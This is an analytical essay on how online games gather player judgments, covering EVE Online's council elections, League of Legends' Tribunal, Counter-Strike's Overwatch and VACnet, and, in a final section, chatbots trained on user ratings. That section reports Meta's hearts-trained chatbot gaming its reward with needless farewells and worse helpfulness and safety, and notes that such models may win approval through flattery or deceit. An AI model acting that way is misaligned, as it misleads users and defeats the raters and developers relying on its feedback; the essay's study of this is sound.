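In 2007, players accused a developer known as T20 at EVE's maker, then called CCP, of leaking valuable blueprints to Band of Brothers, a powerful alliance of players. Jessica Ireland (2013) tells the story in *"Democracy" in a Virtual World*, an anthropology thesis based on fieldwork among players and developers. CCP banned the player who had exposed the leak, deleted forum threads about it and set up an internal affairs bureau. Months of anger followed, and Hilmar Pétursson, the chief executive, decided that CCP had to respond as a government would to charges of corruption, with openness and outside oversight. Players elected the first council in May 2008.

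That council had nine members, who served six-month terms. It later grew to fourteen members with one-year terms. Players now elect ten members, and the company adds two more from the candidates who finished between 11th and 20th. The Ancient Gaming Noob's *Introducing Your CSM21 Representatives* (2026), a blog post by a member of the Goonswarm alliance, notes that the company can use these picks to add missing points of view or to choose people who already agree with it.

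Council members sign a confidentiality agreement. In return they see features before release and talk to developers, online and at meetings in Iceland, but they cannot make the company do anything. The agreement limits what they can tell voters about their work, so voters have little evidence for deciding whether to re-elect a member.

Each account gets one vote. The 29,417 votes in 2018 came from paying accounts, according to Kotaku Australia, so someone who paid for three accounts could vote three times. CCP also screens the candidates, much as LambdaMOO's wizards vetted petitions. In 2021 it rejected every candidate one large coalition first put forward, according to The Nosy Gamer's *The Trains Keep Moving* (2021).

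### Why alliances vote and most players don't

In much of EVE's galaxy, computer-controlled police punish attackers. The police do not operate in null-security space, or "null-sec", where groups of players can conquer and hold solar systems. Players there belong to corporations, which resemble guilds, and corporations form alliances that may have thousands of members.

These alliances have a lot to lose when the rules change. Jump bridges, for instance, let ships travel quickly and safely between two bases in dangerous territory. When CCP proposed changing how they worked, few council members had enough experience of null-sec to explain how the change would affect the players living there. Ireland reports that the stronger alliances then joined forces to take over the next council.

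EVE's alliances were already well equipped to organise votes. An alliance at war needs chat channels, voice servers and commanders whom people obey, and most large alliances are run as dictatorships because voting is too slow in a fight. Their leaders can win an election just by sending out a list of names, which members can copy in a few minutes without knowing anything about the candidates.

Casual players have no such list. Those Ireland interviewed played a few hours a week and felt that voting for a council meant taking a game too seriously. Many never read the official forums where candidates campaign. Some candidates founded parties for players in the safer regions, with mixed success. The Ancient Gaming Noob's *The Road to CSM21* (2026) predicted that most players would ignore the 2026 election, as they do every year.

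CCP Xhagen, the developer who designed the council, wrote that he wanted it to fairly represent the players who vote rather than all players, and that people who organise should get better results than people who don't.

### Elections with one vote per account

Until 2013, each account voted for one candidate, and the candidates with the most votes won. In 2011 a candidate called Krutoj announced he was running alongside an organised coalition of six others. All seven won places, taking five of the nine full seats and two alternate seats, according to Engadget's *EVE Online's sixth CSM election results are in*. Only 14.25% of eligible accounts had voted.

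The Mittani, a leader of Goonswarm who had come first in 2011, won again in 2012 with 10,058 votes. CCP's *CSM 7* reports 4,150 votes for the runner-up and 1,282 for the last of the fourteen winners. The Mittani's votes, about 17% of the total, won his supporters only one seat. If they had split their votes evenly among four candidates, each would have received about 2,514 and all four would have won.

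So this system could give a bloc far more or far less than its share, depending on how well its leaders guessed the number of votes each candidate needed. It also wasted most votes. CCP calculates in *CSM8 Election Statistics* that only 30.3% of the votes in 2012 affected who won the fourteen seats. The rest went to losers or to winners who didn't need them.

### Ranked ballots and how they run out

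Suppose 10,000 accounts cast one vote each to fill ten seats. A bloc of 3,000 divides its votes evenly among ten candidates, who get 300 each. The other 7,000 accounts spread their votes over forty candidates, who get 175 each. The bloc wins all ten seats with 30% of the vote.

In 2013 CCP replaced this system with a form of the single transferable vote, in which voters rank the candidates. Anyone who reaches a certain number of votes, the quota, wins a seat. If a winner has more votes than the quota, the unneeded fraction of each ballot passes to the next name on it. When no one else has reached the quota, the candidate with the fewest votes drops out, and those ballots pass on too. The quota is the smallest whole number of votes that no more than ten candidates can reach:

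quota = ⌊10,000 / (10 + 1)⌋ + 1 = 910

Eleven candidates with 910 votes each would need 10,010 votes, more than the 10,000 cast. The bloc's 3,000 votes cover three quotas with 270 left over, so it wins three seats. The other 7,000 votes cover seven quotas with 630 left over, so the other voters' candidates win the remaining seven seats.

That result depends on the 7,000 ranking one another's candidates. A ballot expires, or is "exhausted", once everyone named on it has been elected or eliminated. Suppose half of the 7,000 name only one candidate, and their ballots are spread evenly across the forty. By the time only six of the forty remain, 2,975 ballots have expired and 7,025 are still in play. EVE's system lowers the quota as ballots expire, here to 639. The bloc's 3,000 votes now cover four quotas, and the others' remaining 4,025 cover six.

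If each of the 7,000 voters names only one candidate, the bloc regains its original advantage. Its ten candidates have 300 votes each and their rivals have 175 each, so the rivals drop out one after another and none of their votes transfer to other candidates.

| Voting method and behaviour of the other 7,000 | Bloc's seats | Others' seats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One vote per account | 10 | 0 |
| Transferable vote, all rank one another's candidates | 3 | 7 |
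| Transferable vote, half name only one candidate | 4 | 6 |
| Transferable vote, all name only one candidate | 10 | 0 |

CCP's *CSM 20* (2025) allows only ten names on a ballot, and 55 candidates ran that year, so even a conscientious voter's ballot can run out of names.

According to CCP's figures for 2013, the 5,349 ballots that listed only one name lost an average of 52% of their value, while those that listed all fourteen lost 0.6%. One bloc persuaded 3,964 accounts to submit the same fourteen names. About 44% of each of those ballots went to the first winner, 39% to the second, 16% to the third and 1% to the fourth, so almost none of their value was wasted. CCP calculates that 85.1% of all votes affected the result, a much higher share than in 2012. The new system helped most voters, but it was least helpful to those who had one favourite and nobody to tell them whom else to list.

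Wormhole players may have lost a council seat in 2018 because of expired ballots. The Nosy Gamer's *Analyzing The CSM 13 Election Round By Round* (2019) follows two candidates from wormhole space, whose inhabitants are traditionally at odds with the null-sec alliances. Tifida, who belonged to a Russian alliance, was eliminated with 754 votes. Of those ballots, 473 expired, and the other candidate, ExookiZ, gained only 31 first-place votes from Tifida's elimination. ExookiZ was then eliminated by five votes. Six more of Tifida's supporters could have prevented that by listing ExookiZ second, although ExookiZ might still have lost in the final round.

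### Bought votes and copied ballots

The 2018 election also brought accusations of vote buying. Screenshots showed a character called "The Judge Vote4CSM" offering 50 million ISK, the game's currency, for each confirmed vote. The character closely resembled The Judge, a council member running for re-election, but the screenshots don't prove who made the offer. CCP had no rule against buying votes. Its liaison with the council said the practice was less effective than getting onto an alliance's ballot and could put other voters off.

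A blogger who studied the published ballots estimated that about 500 votes had been bought for The Judge, who won the last seat by 515 votes, so the purchases could have changed the result. After voting had begun, CCP also disqualified a rival for racial slurs he had used in private chat, which members of an alliance that opposed him had dug up. The disqualification could also have changed the result, because The Judge lost when players reran the count with the rival's votes restored.

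At the advertised price, 500 votes would have cost 25 billion ISK. In the same election, 4,988 accounts listed the first four names on the ballot issued by Goonswarm and its allies, in the order their leaders wanted, and the leaders did not need to bribe them. Buying votes is clearly manipulation, since a bought vote reflects the payment rather than the voter's opinion. Copied votes are harder to judge because some members have thought about the list and agree with it, others trust their leaders to know better, and others just do as they are told. They all submit the same ballot, so nobody can tell from the count which voters hold the opinion they recorded. A developer who receives 5,000 identical ratings has the same problem.

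Copying ballots was common by 2021. The Nosy Gamer found nine different ballots that had each been submitted by more than 400 accounts, and together these made up 34.8% of the 38,086 votes. Not all of them came from null-sec blocs, since 772 accounts named only I Beast and 765 listed candidates from outside null-sec. Without those two groups, the share falls to about 31%. Null-sec blocs won seven of the ten seats, but they also received votes that weren't exact copies, because many members changed a few names and some unaffiliated players presumably liked their candidates.

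CCP had promised in 2019 to give players more reasons to vote. In 2025 it offered a free ship to every account that voted, and 49,870 did, the second-highest total on record, according to CCP's *Here's Your CSM 20!* (2025). In 2026 the total fell by about a third, to 32,675. We can't say how many people voted to get the ship, because we don't know their reasons for voting.

In 2026, Goonswarm got 6,470 accounts to submit the same ballot, about 20% of the total and a little over two quotas. It won three of the ten elected seats, so its third candidate needed help from other voters. Fraternity and Brave, with 2,029 and 1,081 copied ballots, won one seat each. Counting the company's two picks, null-sec players held six of the twelve places. The ranked system probably helps explain why they fell far short of winning every seat, which a bloc can do when each account has one vote.

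### What an advisory council can achieve

Some people think organised players should have most of the seats because they know the game best. Engadget argued in 2011 that the council needed people heavily involved in EVE, since CCP's employees could not be power players. Developers told Ireland much the same, and one called the members "super users". The dispute over jump bridges supports this view, because a council without null-sec experience gave poor advice about null-sec. But an alliance leader may know little about why newcomers leave, and has an interest in keeping the rules that made the alliance strong. One member told Ireland that councillors agreed on 95 to 98% of issues. If so, a bloc's control of the council matters mainly on the few issues where its interests differ from other players'.

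Another defence is that the council only advises, so a faction that captures it gains little. Ireland's account of 2011 shows how much influence an advisory body can have. CCP was preparing an expansion called Incarna, which gave pilots human bodies and sold them clothes, including a $68 monocle. The outgoing council warned against it and published an open letter, with little effect. Then someone leaked a company newsletter that discussed selling combat advantages. Players protested in the game, and CCP flew the new council, led by The Mittani, to Iceland for an emergency meeting.

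CCP's staff tried to insert marketing language into the minutes of that meeting, and the council refused to approve the minutes. Its members could not reveal what had happened, but they could tell their many contacts in the gaming press that they were unhappy. About three weeks after the minutes finally came out, CCP had lost roughly 8% of its accounts. Pétursson apologised to players, refocused the company on spaceships and laid off 20% of its staff.

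Several of the people Ireland interviewed credited the press and the cancellations rather than the council. They have a point, since the previous council had raised the same objections and CCP had ignored it. Ireland replies that the new members succeeded because they behaved like alliance leaders and used every means available, including the press. The organisation that had won them their seats also gave them an audience, so their influence went well beyond their formal powers. On this occasion they used that influence for a cause many other players shared.

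The same council made it harder for outsiders to take part. CCP Xhagen had intended players to debate proposals on a public forum until they agreed. The council would then vote on the proposals and pass them to the developers. The 2011 council abolished those votes, relied more on direct messages and informal chats, and presented a united front in public. Members had good reasons, because the forum was full of unworkable ideas and CCP had only added approved proposals to a backlog. But players who knew a councillor or belonged to the right alliance now had a better chance of being heard than those who posted on the forum.

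A Tale in the Desert, a smaller online game set in ancient Egypt, gave its players more direct power by letting them vote on laws and elect someone who could ban other players. Ireland notes that developers of a small game can often carry out players' decisions at a reasonable cost, while a change to EVE may take several departments months. A faction that captures EVE's council still has to persuade the company, whereas in A Tale in the Desert a faction's elected candidate could ban an opponent directly. Training an AI on ratings can carry a similar risk if nobody reviews the results, because whoever dominates the ratings changes the model without persuading anyone.

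### Accounts that never vote

Turnout in 2012 was only 16.63%, so The Mittani's votes came from less than 3% of eligible accounts. A transferable vote would have given his supporters a fairer share of the seats relative to other voters, but it could not have represented the 83% of accounts that didn't vote, because it can only transfer preferences marked on ballots.

Training a chatbot on ratings has the same limit. A proportional rule can limit an organised group's influence to its share of the raters but, like Cobot's separate policies, it provides no information about users who never rate an answer.

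Developers sometimes try to correct for this by giving more weight to feedback from groups that seldom respond. CCP reports that women made up 5.11% of EVE's users in 2012 but only 3.51% of its voters. Counting each woman's vote as 1.46 votes and each man's as 0.98 would make each group's share of the vote match its share of users. But the correction works only if the women who voted wanted the same things as the women who didn't. If most of the women who voted belonged to null-sec alliances and most of those who didn't vote played alone, the extra weight would go to the alliances.

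Rewards such as EVE's free ship can bring in more voters, but people who vote to get the ship may pick names at random or copy the first list they find. A developer who wants to know what silent users think has to survey a random sample of them and persuade most of that sample to answer.

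## Player juries that trained classifiers in League of Legends and Counter-Strike

The makers of two competitive games, League of Legends and Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, asked experienced players who volunteered to review a record of what one accused player had done and decide whether that player was guilty. The verdicts led to bans. They also gave programmers many labelled examples for training a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, to predict what a jury would decide.

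League of Legends and Counter-Strike are played in separate matches rather than in a persistent world. The two teams are often made up of strangers who part when the match ends, so a bully doesn't have to live among his victims as he would in LambdaMOO. But his account persists, and the operator can collect complaints about it from many matches.

### How the Tribunal worked

In League of Legends, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base, usually in 30 to 40 minutes. One player can ruin a match for four teammates, for example by "intentional feeding", which means repeatedly letting the enemy kill his character so that the enemy grows stronger. Riot Games, the game's maker, opened a jury system called the Tribunal in North America and Western Europe in May 2011 and in South Korea in November 2012.

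After a match, any player could report any other under one of ten categories, such as verbal abuse or intentional feeding. Kwak, Blackburn and Han (2015) explain in *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games* that a player came before the Tribunal only after collecting hundreds of reports. Riot then combined up to five of the reported matches, picked at random, into one case. Jurors saw the chat logs, the scores and the reporters' comments, but no names. Between 100 and 150 jurors voted on each case, and the majority decided whether to punish or pardon the player. Penalties ranged from a one-week ban to a permanent one.

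Bundling several matches into one case protected players who had lost their temper once or were bad at the game. "Unskilled player" was one of the ten headings for reports, but Riot did not punish anyone for it and kept those reports out of the Tribunal. Players knew this, so an angry teammate could choose "intentional feeding", which means dying on purpose, instead. Jurors who looked at several matches had a better chance of telling whether the deaths were intentional.

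The reports alone were a poor measure of conduct. The matches in these cases drew a median of one report each, although four to nine other players had been exposed to the behaviour. Players accused of feeding or helping the enemy had won fewer than 15% of those matches. Feeding causes defeats, but losing teams also look for someone to blame. When the word "report" appeared in the chat that both teams could read, the odds that an opponent reported the feeder were about 16 times as high. Kwak and colleagues conclude that a direct appeal overcomes bystanders' reluctance to act. That may be true, but blatant feeding would also produce more appeals and more reports.

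Jurors pardoned accused players less often when those players had been on the losing side. The researchers had expected more leniency in these cases, because sore losers might have reported the accused unfairly. Jurors could see who had won, so they may have shared the losers' bias, or the losers' complaints may have been more justified.

Some games punish players without a jury. *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games* (Blackburn and Kwak, 2014) describes how Dota 2, a rival of League of Legends, automatically muted players whom enough others had reported. Players complained that griefers used those reports to silence innocent people. Riot's jurors could acquit reported players, but they voted to punish in 81% of North American cases, 85% of Korean ones and 86% of Western European ones.

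### Rewards for voting with the majority

At first, Riot paid jurors five Influence Points, a game currency, only for each vote that matched the majority's. Blackburn and Kwak valued five points at about two US cents. Riot later dropped the payment. It also gave jurors an accuracy score and a ranking. Since jurors had only the final verdict to compare their votes with, "accuracy" presumably meant agreement with the majority.

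Suppose a juror believes the accused is innocent but thinks there is a 70% chance that most other jurors will vote to punish. Voting to punish earns 3.5 points on average, while voting honestly to pardon earns 1.5. A juror who always voted to punish without reading anything would have earned points in more than 80% of cases.

Riot limited how many cases a juror could judge in a day, set a minimum time for each and let jurors skip difficult ones. These measures slowed careless jurors but did not change which vote paid better. Two cents is a small incentive, and many jurors probably cared more about getting rid of people who spoiled their matches. The totals do not show how many jurors voted against their own judgement.

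Jurors could not see one another's votes before casting their own, but they later saw the outcome and how strongly the jury had agreed, so they could learn over time what other jurors tended to punish. A company that pays its raters for agreeing with one another gives them the same incentive to predict other people's judgments. Its reward model would then learn partly from what raters thought of an answer and partly from what they expected other raters to think.

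### Predicting the verdicts

In April 2013 Blackburn and Kwak collected the Tribunal's available cases from the three regions. The cases contained more than 10 million reports on 1.46 million accused players, along with the verdicts. Blackburn and Kwak used this data to train a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, each of which sorts cases through a series of simple tests. The model's inputs came from players' performance, the reports and the chat.

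Blackburn and Kwak write in their summary that the model told guilty from innocent behaviour about 80% of the time and recognised overwhelming agreement on innocence about 88% of the time. These figures are values of the area under the curve (AUC), not accuracy rates. The AUC for the first task is the probability that the model gives a random case that the jury punished a higher guilt score than a random case that it pardoned. Guessing gives 0.5, and the model reached 0.799. It reached 0.881 for identifying cases in which jurors voted overwhelmingly to pardon, but only 0.746 for overwhelming votes to punish.

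The difference between AUC and accuracy matters because the verdicts were so lopsided. A program that always answered "punish" would have matched the jury in more than 80% of cases, but its AUC would be 0.5 because it couldn't tell any two cases apart. In both measures, "guilty" means only that the jurors voted to punish.

Blackburn and Kwak also trained separate models on cases decided by a bare, a strong and an overwhelming majority, then tested each model on all three kinds. The model trained on overwhelming majorities did best on every kind, even the cases that had divided the jurors. A developer with limited money might therefore train a better model on examples that raters agree on than on a larger number of disputed ones.

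The most informative feature was the average pleasantness of the words the accused player had typed. The researchers calculated it from a list of 1,034 English words that volunteers had rated from 1 to 9. Players whom the jury punished averaged 5.73, and those it pardoned averaged 5.78. That difference is too small to judge a player by, and the model did much better when it combined chat with other evidence. The second most informative feature was the number of reports from teammates. Jurors also saw these reports, so the model may have learned partly how jurors respond to accusations.

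Players could try to fool such a model, for example by replacing an insult with a sarcastic "Wow, you are a great player!" Blackburn and Kwak reply that abuse does harm only if it hurts someone, and that a feeder who has to fight back to avoid detection does less damage to his team. Their argument works for feeders but is less convincing for sarcasm, which people understand easily and a list of pleasant words does not capture.

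The researchers thought their model might be able to replace the jurors with no real loss of accuracy. Riot had reported about 80% agreement between the Tribunal and its own staff, which looked similar to the model's 80%. But the model's figure is an AUC rather than an agreement rate, and it measures how well the model predicted the jurors' decisions, not the staff's. Even a model that agreed with the jurors in 80% of cases might agree with Riot's staff in only 60%, if it disagreed with the jurors in different cases from those where the jurors disagreed with the staff.

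Their more cautious proposal, to have a model handle the clear cases and leave the doubtful ones to people, is better supported. They considered it most important to get right the cases that jurors voted overwhelmingly to pardon, because a player Riot wrongly punishes may quit, while a player it wrongly pardons will come back to the Tribunal if he keeps misbehaving.

### Riot's claims about reform

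Riot reported that by March 2013 jurors had cast 105 million votes and the Tribunal had reformed 280,000 players. It also said that half of the players the Tribunal warned had reformed. Blackburn and Kwak repeat these figures but could not check them, and Riot did not compare the players with similar offenders who received no warning. Anyone who has just collected hundreds of reports may be going through an unusually bad spell, so some would have calmed down anyway. Others may have quit or come back under a new name. Kwak and colleagues' data had no names and did not show how anyone behaved before or after a case.

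Riot took the Tribunal offline in 2014. The next year it began testing automated penalties that could reach a player within minutes of a match. The speed was an advantage, because a Tribunal case could not begin until the accused had spoiled many matches. But by closing the jury, Riot also stopped getting new verdicts from players on what they considered abusive.

### Overwatch and VACnet

Valve, which makes Counter-Strike, used a player jury system called Overwatch mainly against cheating. In Counter-Strike: Global Offensive, a team shooter, cheaters could use an "aimbot", which aims for them, or a "wallhack", which lets them see opponents through walls. When Overwatch was in beta, PC Gamer's *CS:GO community to regulate itself through "Overwatch"* described how experienced players would review reports and watch replays. Jurors later needed more than 100 competitive wins and at least 350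 hours of play, according to Dot Esports.

An automated coordinator at Valve chose matches from players' reports. According to the Counter-Strike Wiki, jurors were to convict only if they were sure beyond a reasonable doubt. This was a stricter standard than the Tribunal's simple choice between punishing and pardoning.

In 2016 John McDonald, a programmer at Valve, noticed that players seemed to talk about nothing but cheating. He and his colleagues spent about a year on VACnet, a neural network that looks for cheating in how people play. PC Gamer's *Valve has 1,700 CPUs working non-stop to bust CS:GO cheaters* describes the system, based on a talk he gave in 2018. For each shot, VACnet received the weapon, the distance, the result and the movement of the player's aim from half a second before firing to a quarter of a second after. It used 140 shots from eight rounds to estimate how likely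 a human juror would be to convict the player.

When the estimate was high, VACnet sent the case to Overwatch. Jurors still decided the verdict, as Edgegap's *Anti Cheat Deep Dive* points out, and Valve used their verdicts as labels to train the next version of the network.

Valve could check far more play with a network than with jurors. Players completed about 600,000 full-size matches a day, and each match needed four minutes of computation, so Valve needed about 1,700 processors running continuously. McDonald (2018), in *Robocalypse Now*, says that regular retraining let the network detect new cheats within hours of their appearance, and that certain types of cheating fell by a factor of one hundred. These are Valve's own figures.

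### Why a conviction rate is not an accuracy rate

McDonald reported that jurors convicted in 15 to 30% of the cases that came from players' reports and in 80 to 95% of those that VACnet submitted. These rates don't measure the overall accuracy of players or VACnet, because they leave out every cheater whom nobody submitted.

Suppose that 1,000 people are cheating and that jurors always reach the right verdict. The numbers in this table are invented.

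| Source of cases | Cases | Convictions | Conviction rate | Cheaters missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Players' reports | 2,000 | 400 | 20% | 600 |
| VACnet | 200 | 180 | 90% | 820 |

VACnet makes much better use of the jurors' time here, because they review about 1.1 cases for each conviction, compared with five for players' reports. But players' reports catch more than twice as many cheaters. Valve's two conviction rates don't measure how many cheaters VACnet missed.

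Jurors were supposed to acquit if they had some doubt, so the 70 to 85% of reported players who were not convicted must have included some cheaters who hid it well.

VACnet also had an advantage because Valve trained it to predict which cases jurors would find convincing. Its high conviction rate therefore shows that the training worked, but not that the jurors were right. If jurors had often mistaken brilliant honest players for cheaters, VACnet would have learned to send them more such players, and its conviction rate would have stayed high.

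### Cheats the jurors never saw

Valve tackled aimbots first because they leave evidence at a definite moment, when a player shoots. McDonald conceded that subtler cheats remained difficult. Suppose half of all cheaters used obvious aimbots and half used wallhacks discreetly. If VACnet recognised only the aimbots and chose every case, jurors would never see the wallhacks, and the next version of the network would have no examples of them labelled as cheating. If Valve also treated every player it had not submitted to jurors as honest, it would train the network to classify wallhackers as honest. Jurors would still convict in nine cases out of ten, so the figures would not reveal the problem.

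Valve avoided the worst of this by keeping players' reports as a second source of cases. McDonald explained that when jurors identified a new kind of cheat, VACnet could learn to detect it too. The low conviction rate for these reports was partly a tradeoff for finding cheats that VACnet could not yet detect.

But players can report only what they suspect, and someone who uses a wallhack carefully may just seem to have good instincts. To find out what both sources miss, a developer would have to give jurors some matches chosen at random from those that nobody had flagged. If 1% of those players were cheating, 1,000 reviews would include about ten cheaters. Jurors would find this tedious and might not recognise all ten, but no other use of their time would estimate as well how many cheaters were going undetected. Similarly, a chatbot company that has people check only the answers its automatic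 filter flags will learn nothing from those checks about the harmful answers the filter lets through.

Jurors' time was scarce, especially after Counter-Strike became free to play in 2018 and reports piled up. A British teenager who goes by 2Eggs responded by building HestiaNet, an AI system that analysed Overwatch cases much faster than a person could. McDonald's talk inspired the system, according to Kotaku Australia. HestiaNet identified more than 14,000 cheaters, although Rock Paper Shotgun's *Teenager identifies over 14,000 CS:GO cheaters with homebrewed AI* notes that Valve's software may deserve much of the credit.

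An automated juror helps with the backlog but weakens the training data if its verdicts count as human ones. If it judges 100 cases in the time a person needs for one, it supplies as many labels as 100 people, but all of its labels share the same blind spots. Human jurors had been useful to VACnet because they could notice things that a network had missed, and a network trained on another network's verdicts loses some of that benefit. It is unclear how many of Overwatch's verdicts came from HestiaNet, so this is a risk and not a measured effect on VACnet.

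Valve removed Overwatch on 22 March 2023, in an update whose notes did not mention it.

### The labelling portal of 2026

More than three years later, Valve brought the idea back for the current game, Counter-Strike 2. In August 2026 it invited a limited number of players to review suspicious play (Понікарчик, 2026, *Valve Returns Overwatch to CS2*). Labellers watch clips of about three minutes and look for aiming assistance, wallhacks, scripts that automate movement, and bots. Their answers are used to train VACnet but do not directly trigger a penalty for the player in the clip.

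This reverses the 2018 division of labour that McDonald described, in which the network proposed cases and people decided them. In 2026, people supply labels and automated systems impose penalties. By May, the game had begun to list VACnet as the source of some bans, according to Hawk Live's *CS2 updated its anti-cheat and ban system*. A malicious labeller can no longer directly help to ban an enemy, but jurors can also no longer stop the network from wrongly banning a player.

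Valve's automatic system can remove a player from a match for suspicious behaviour and bar them from competitive play for at least a day (Antipov, 2026, *Читеры в панике*). A permanent ban is a separate penalty. Players in the suspect's group sometimes receive the temporary penalty too, so a cheater's friends can suffer for the association, as some residents apparently did in Second Life. Valve accepts that the system makes mistakes, and it can reverse them. *Читеры нашли способ банить честных игроков в CS2. Античит попал в ловушку* (Antipov, 2026) relays unconfirmed reports that cheaters can provoke honest players into behaviour that triggers a penalty. If the reports are true, Valve has the same problem that Ultima Online had when killers turned innocent mages into criminals.

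The new portal may also have the old weakness in choosing cases. PCGURU's *Még mindig nem CS:GO a CS2, de már az Overwatchot visszakaptuk* (2026) says the system picks the suspicious scenes. Labellers can then correct its false alarms, but they cannot flag cheats in scenes it never shows them.

On 29 July Valve fixed a bug that had let some malicious players avoid VACnet's checks altogether, according to ExitLag's *CS2 VACnet Update* and PlayGround.ru's *VAC ожил*. Since VACnet never processed those players, they could not have lowered its conviction rate or appeared among its errors.

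It is hard to tell how much the labels have helped. In September players were still complaining that the game had no working anti-cheat, according to GamesRadar+'s *Counter-Strike 2 update adds new 3v3 mode, music, and chicken eggs*. From 9 October they reported a surge of matches stopped midway by the system, and cheat sellers told customers to avoid ranked play. Valve had not explained the surge, and Antipov says nobody outside the company knows whether the new labels contributed to it. On 3 December GRYOnline.pl's *W co trzecim meczu był „jawny oszust”, teraz zniknęli niemal całkowicie* reported that blatant cheaters, once present in every third match, had almost vanished. That is a large improvement for honest players, but it concerns the cheaters who are easiest for both players and a network to detect.

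### When more jurors make the verdict worse

Both companies relied on the idea that a group judges better than one person. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 when this is true. Suppose that each juror is right with probability p, that they judge independently, and that the majority decides. With eleven jurors, at least six must be right, so the chance of a correct verdict is

P = Σ C(11, k) p^k (1 − p)^(11 − k), summed from k = 6 to k = 11

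where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k jurors are right. If each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem says that when p is above one half, adding jurors brings this figure ever closer to 100%.

But when p is below one half, adding jurors brings the majority's chance of being right closer to zero. Suppose an honest player reacts so quickly that each juror has only a 40% chance of recognising that he is innocent. A majority of eleven jurors would clear him only about 25% of the time. Jurors who are right in 70% of cases overall could still do this badly on one type of case.

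The table also covers two variations, one limited to verdicts on which at least nine of the eleven jurors agreed and one with 101 jurors, about as many as the Tribunal used.

| Chance that the verdict is right | Each juror right 70% of the time | Each juror right 40% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority of 11 | 92% | 25% |
| Verdicts with at least 9 of 11 agreeing | 99.8% | 5% |
| Majority of 101 | over 99.9% | 2% |

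If a classifier trained on these verdicts reproduces them faithfully, it will be right about 92% of the time on the first type of case and 25% on the second. But it may instead give each type of case its most common verdict. Eleven jurors convict the quick but honest player three times in four, so such a classifier would convict these players every time.

The second row shows how Blackburn and Kwak's best training method could go wrong. They got better predictions by training only on cases with overwhelming agreement, which also removes nearly all the wrong labels when jurors are usually right. But when jurors share a mistake, this raises the proportion of wrong labels. For the quick but honest players, 75% of all verdicts are wrong, compared with 95% of those on which at least nine jurors agree. Blackburn and Kwak could not have detected this, because they tested their models against other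 verdicts by the same jurors.

Jurors also need to judge independently. If seven of the eleven always copy the same streamer, they decide every case, and the jury is right no more often than the streamer. Riot helped by hiding jurors' votes from one another until the verdict, but every juror still saw the same accusers' comments and had the same reason to guess how the others would vote. Cheating can also spread among players who see others get away with it. That might make jurors more suspicious or more tolerant, but either way it would shift many of them in the same direction.

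### Facts and standards

Condorcet's calculation requires a right answer that does not depend on what the jurors think. Counter-Strike has one for most accusations, because a player either was or was not running an aimbot. Jurors had to infer this from a replay, but Valve could test their accuracy by running known cheats on its own accounts, mixing those matches with honest ones, and counting how often jurors and VACnet judged them correctly. Valve could then estimate p for each kind of cheat and see where a majority was likely to be wrong.

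Some of the Tribunal's cases were also about facts, such as whether a player meant to die, which has a true answer even if only he knows it. Whether a remark was abusive depends on the standard of the people judging it. Kwak and colleagues found that Korean jurors pardoned 17.1% of reports of verbal abuse and offensive language, compared with 14.3% in North America and 9.7% in Western Europe. But Korean jurors were the harshest when the charge was feeding or helping the enemy, voting overwhelmingly to punish 48% of the time, compared with 27% in North America and 24% in Western Europe.

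The researchers attribute this to a Korean gaming culture in which players value the group's success and are hard on its weakest member. Jurors there may have sympathised with someone who shouted at a bad teammate. This is plausible, but the researchers did not interview jurors, and the players accused in Korea may have said milder things than those accused in Europe. Even if the chat logs had been identical, the difference would not show that either group was wrong, as it would if Korean and European juries disagreed about whether the same player was using an aimbot.

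A larger jury can make verdicts on abuse more consistent without making them more correct. If 60% of potential jurors would punish a certain remark, a random jury of 125 will vote to punish it about 99% of the time. That verdict reliably matches the majority view among potential jurors, but they were all volunteers who had played for many hours. Newcomers, or players who had already left because of the insults, might have judged the same remarks differently. Riot's staff were less lenient than the Tribunal, but we can't tell which of them was right from the cases on which they disagreed, just as we can't tell from the anger of Twixt's opponents whether he deserved it.

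A developer who trains a classifier to detect abuse must therefore choose whose standard it should apply before measuring its accuracy. That choice also affects how long the training data stay useful. Cheaters keep changing their methods, but a correct verdict that someone used a wallhack in 2018 is still correct, and newer verdicts train the network to recognize new signs. Verdicts on insults go out of date once players change their minds about what is acceptable.

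## Chatbots trained on their users' reactions

The jurors in League of Legends judged strangers from a written record, and the accused could not speak to them. Chatbot users rate answers addressed to themselves, sometimes in the middle of a long personal conversation, so an answer can influence the person rating it. A model trained on such ratings may learn to win approval by flattery or deceit. Users can also manipulate the model by approving answers in order to change what it tells other people.

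### Hearts and goodbyes

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart to a message they like, and do so about once in every 1,000 messages. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained versions of the chatbot to earn more hearts. The researchers chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts better predicted whether a new user would still be active in the second week. A rate of hearts 10 percentage points higher on the first day went with 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for thumbs up.

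The researchers built a reward model from a million messages, selected so that 10% had hearts, because hearts were otherwise too rare to learn from. The model estimated the probability that the latest message had received a heart, given up to ten turns of conversation. Its AUC on new conversations was 0.85. The researchers also used it to score ten earlier versions of the chatbot, and the scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the versions' results in A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions. But Meta had not trained any of those ten to earn hearts, so the correlation does not show that the score stays reliable once a chatbot is trained to raise it.

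Meta combined this reward with two others based on expert annotators' judgements, one for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and one for safety (weighted 0.3). It then compared three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model that differed only in the weight on hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from users.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
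| Hearts per 100,000 messages | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The version that gave hearts the most weight earned 28% more of them, mostly in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The middle version's 9.7% gain is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from below 1% to almost 19%, and is probably too narrow because the calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may have sent many.

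The goodbyes arose because people often leave a heart as they end a conversation. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have a heart, so training favoured farewells whether or not the user wanted to leave. In one example, the most heavily optimised version responded to a user's gibberish by repeatedly saying goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without hearts. Cobot's rewards had a similar flaw, since it credited every hug to its most recent action.

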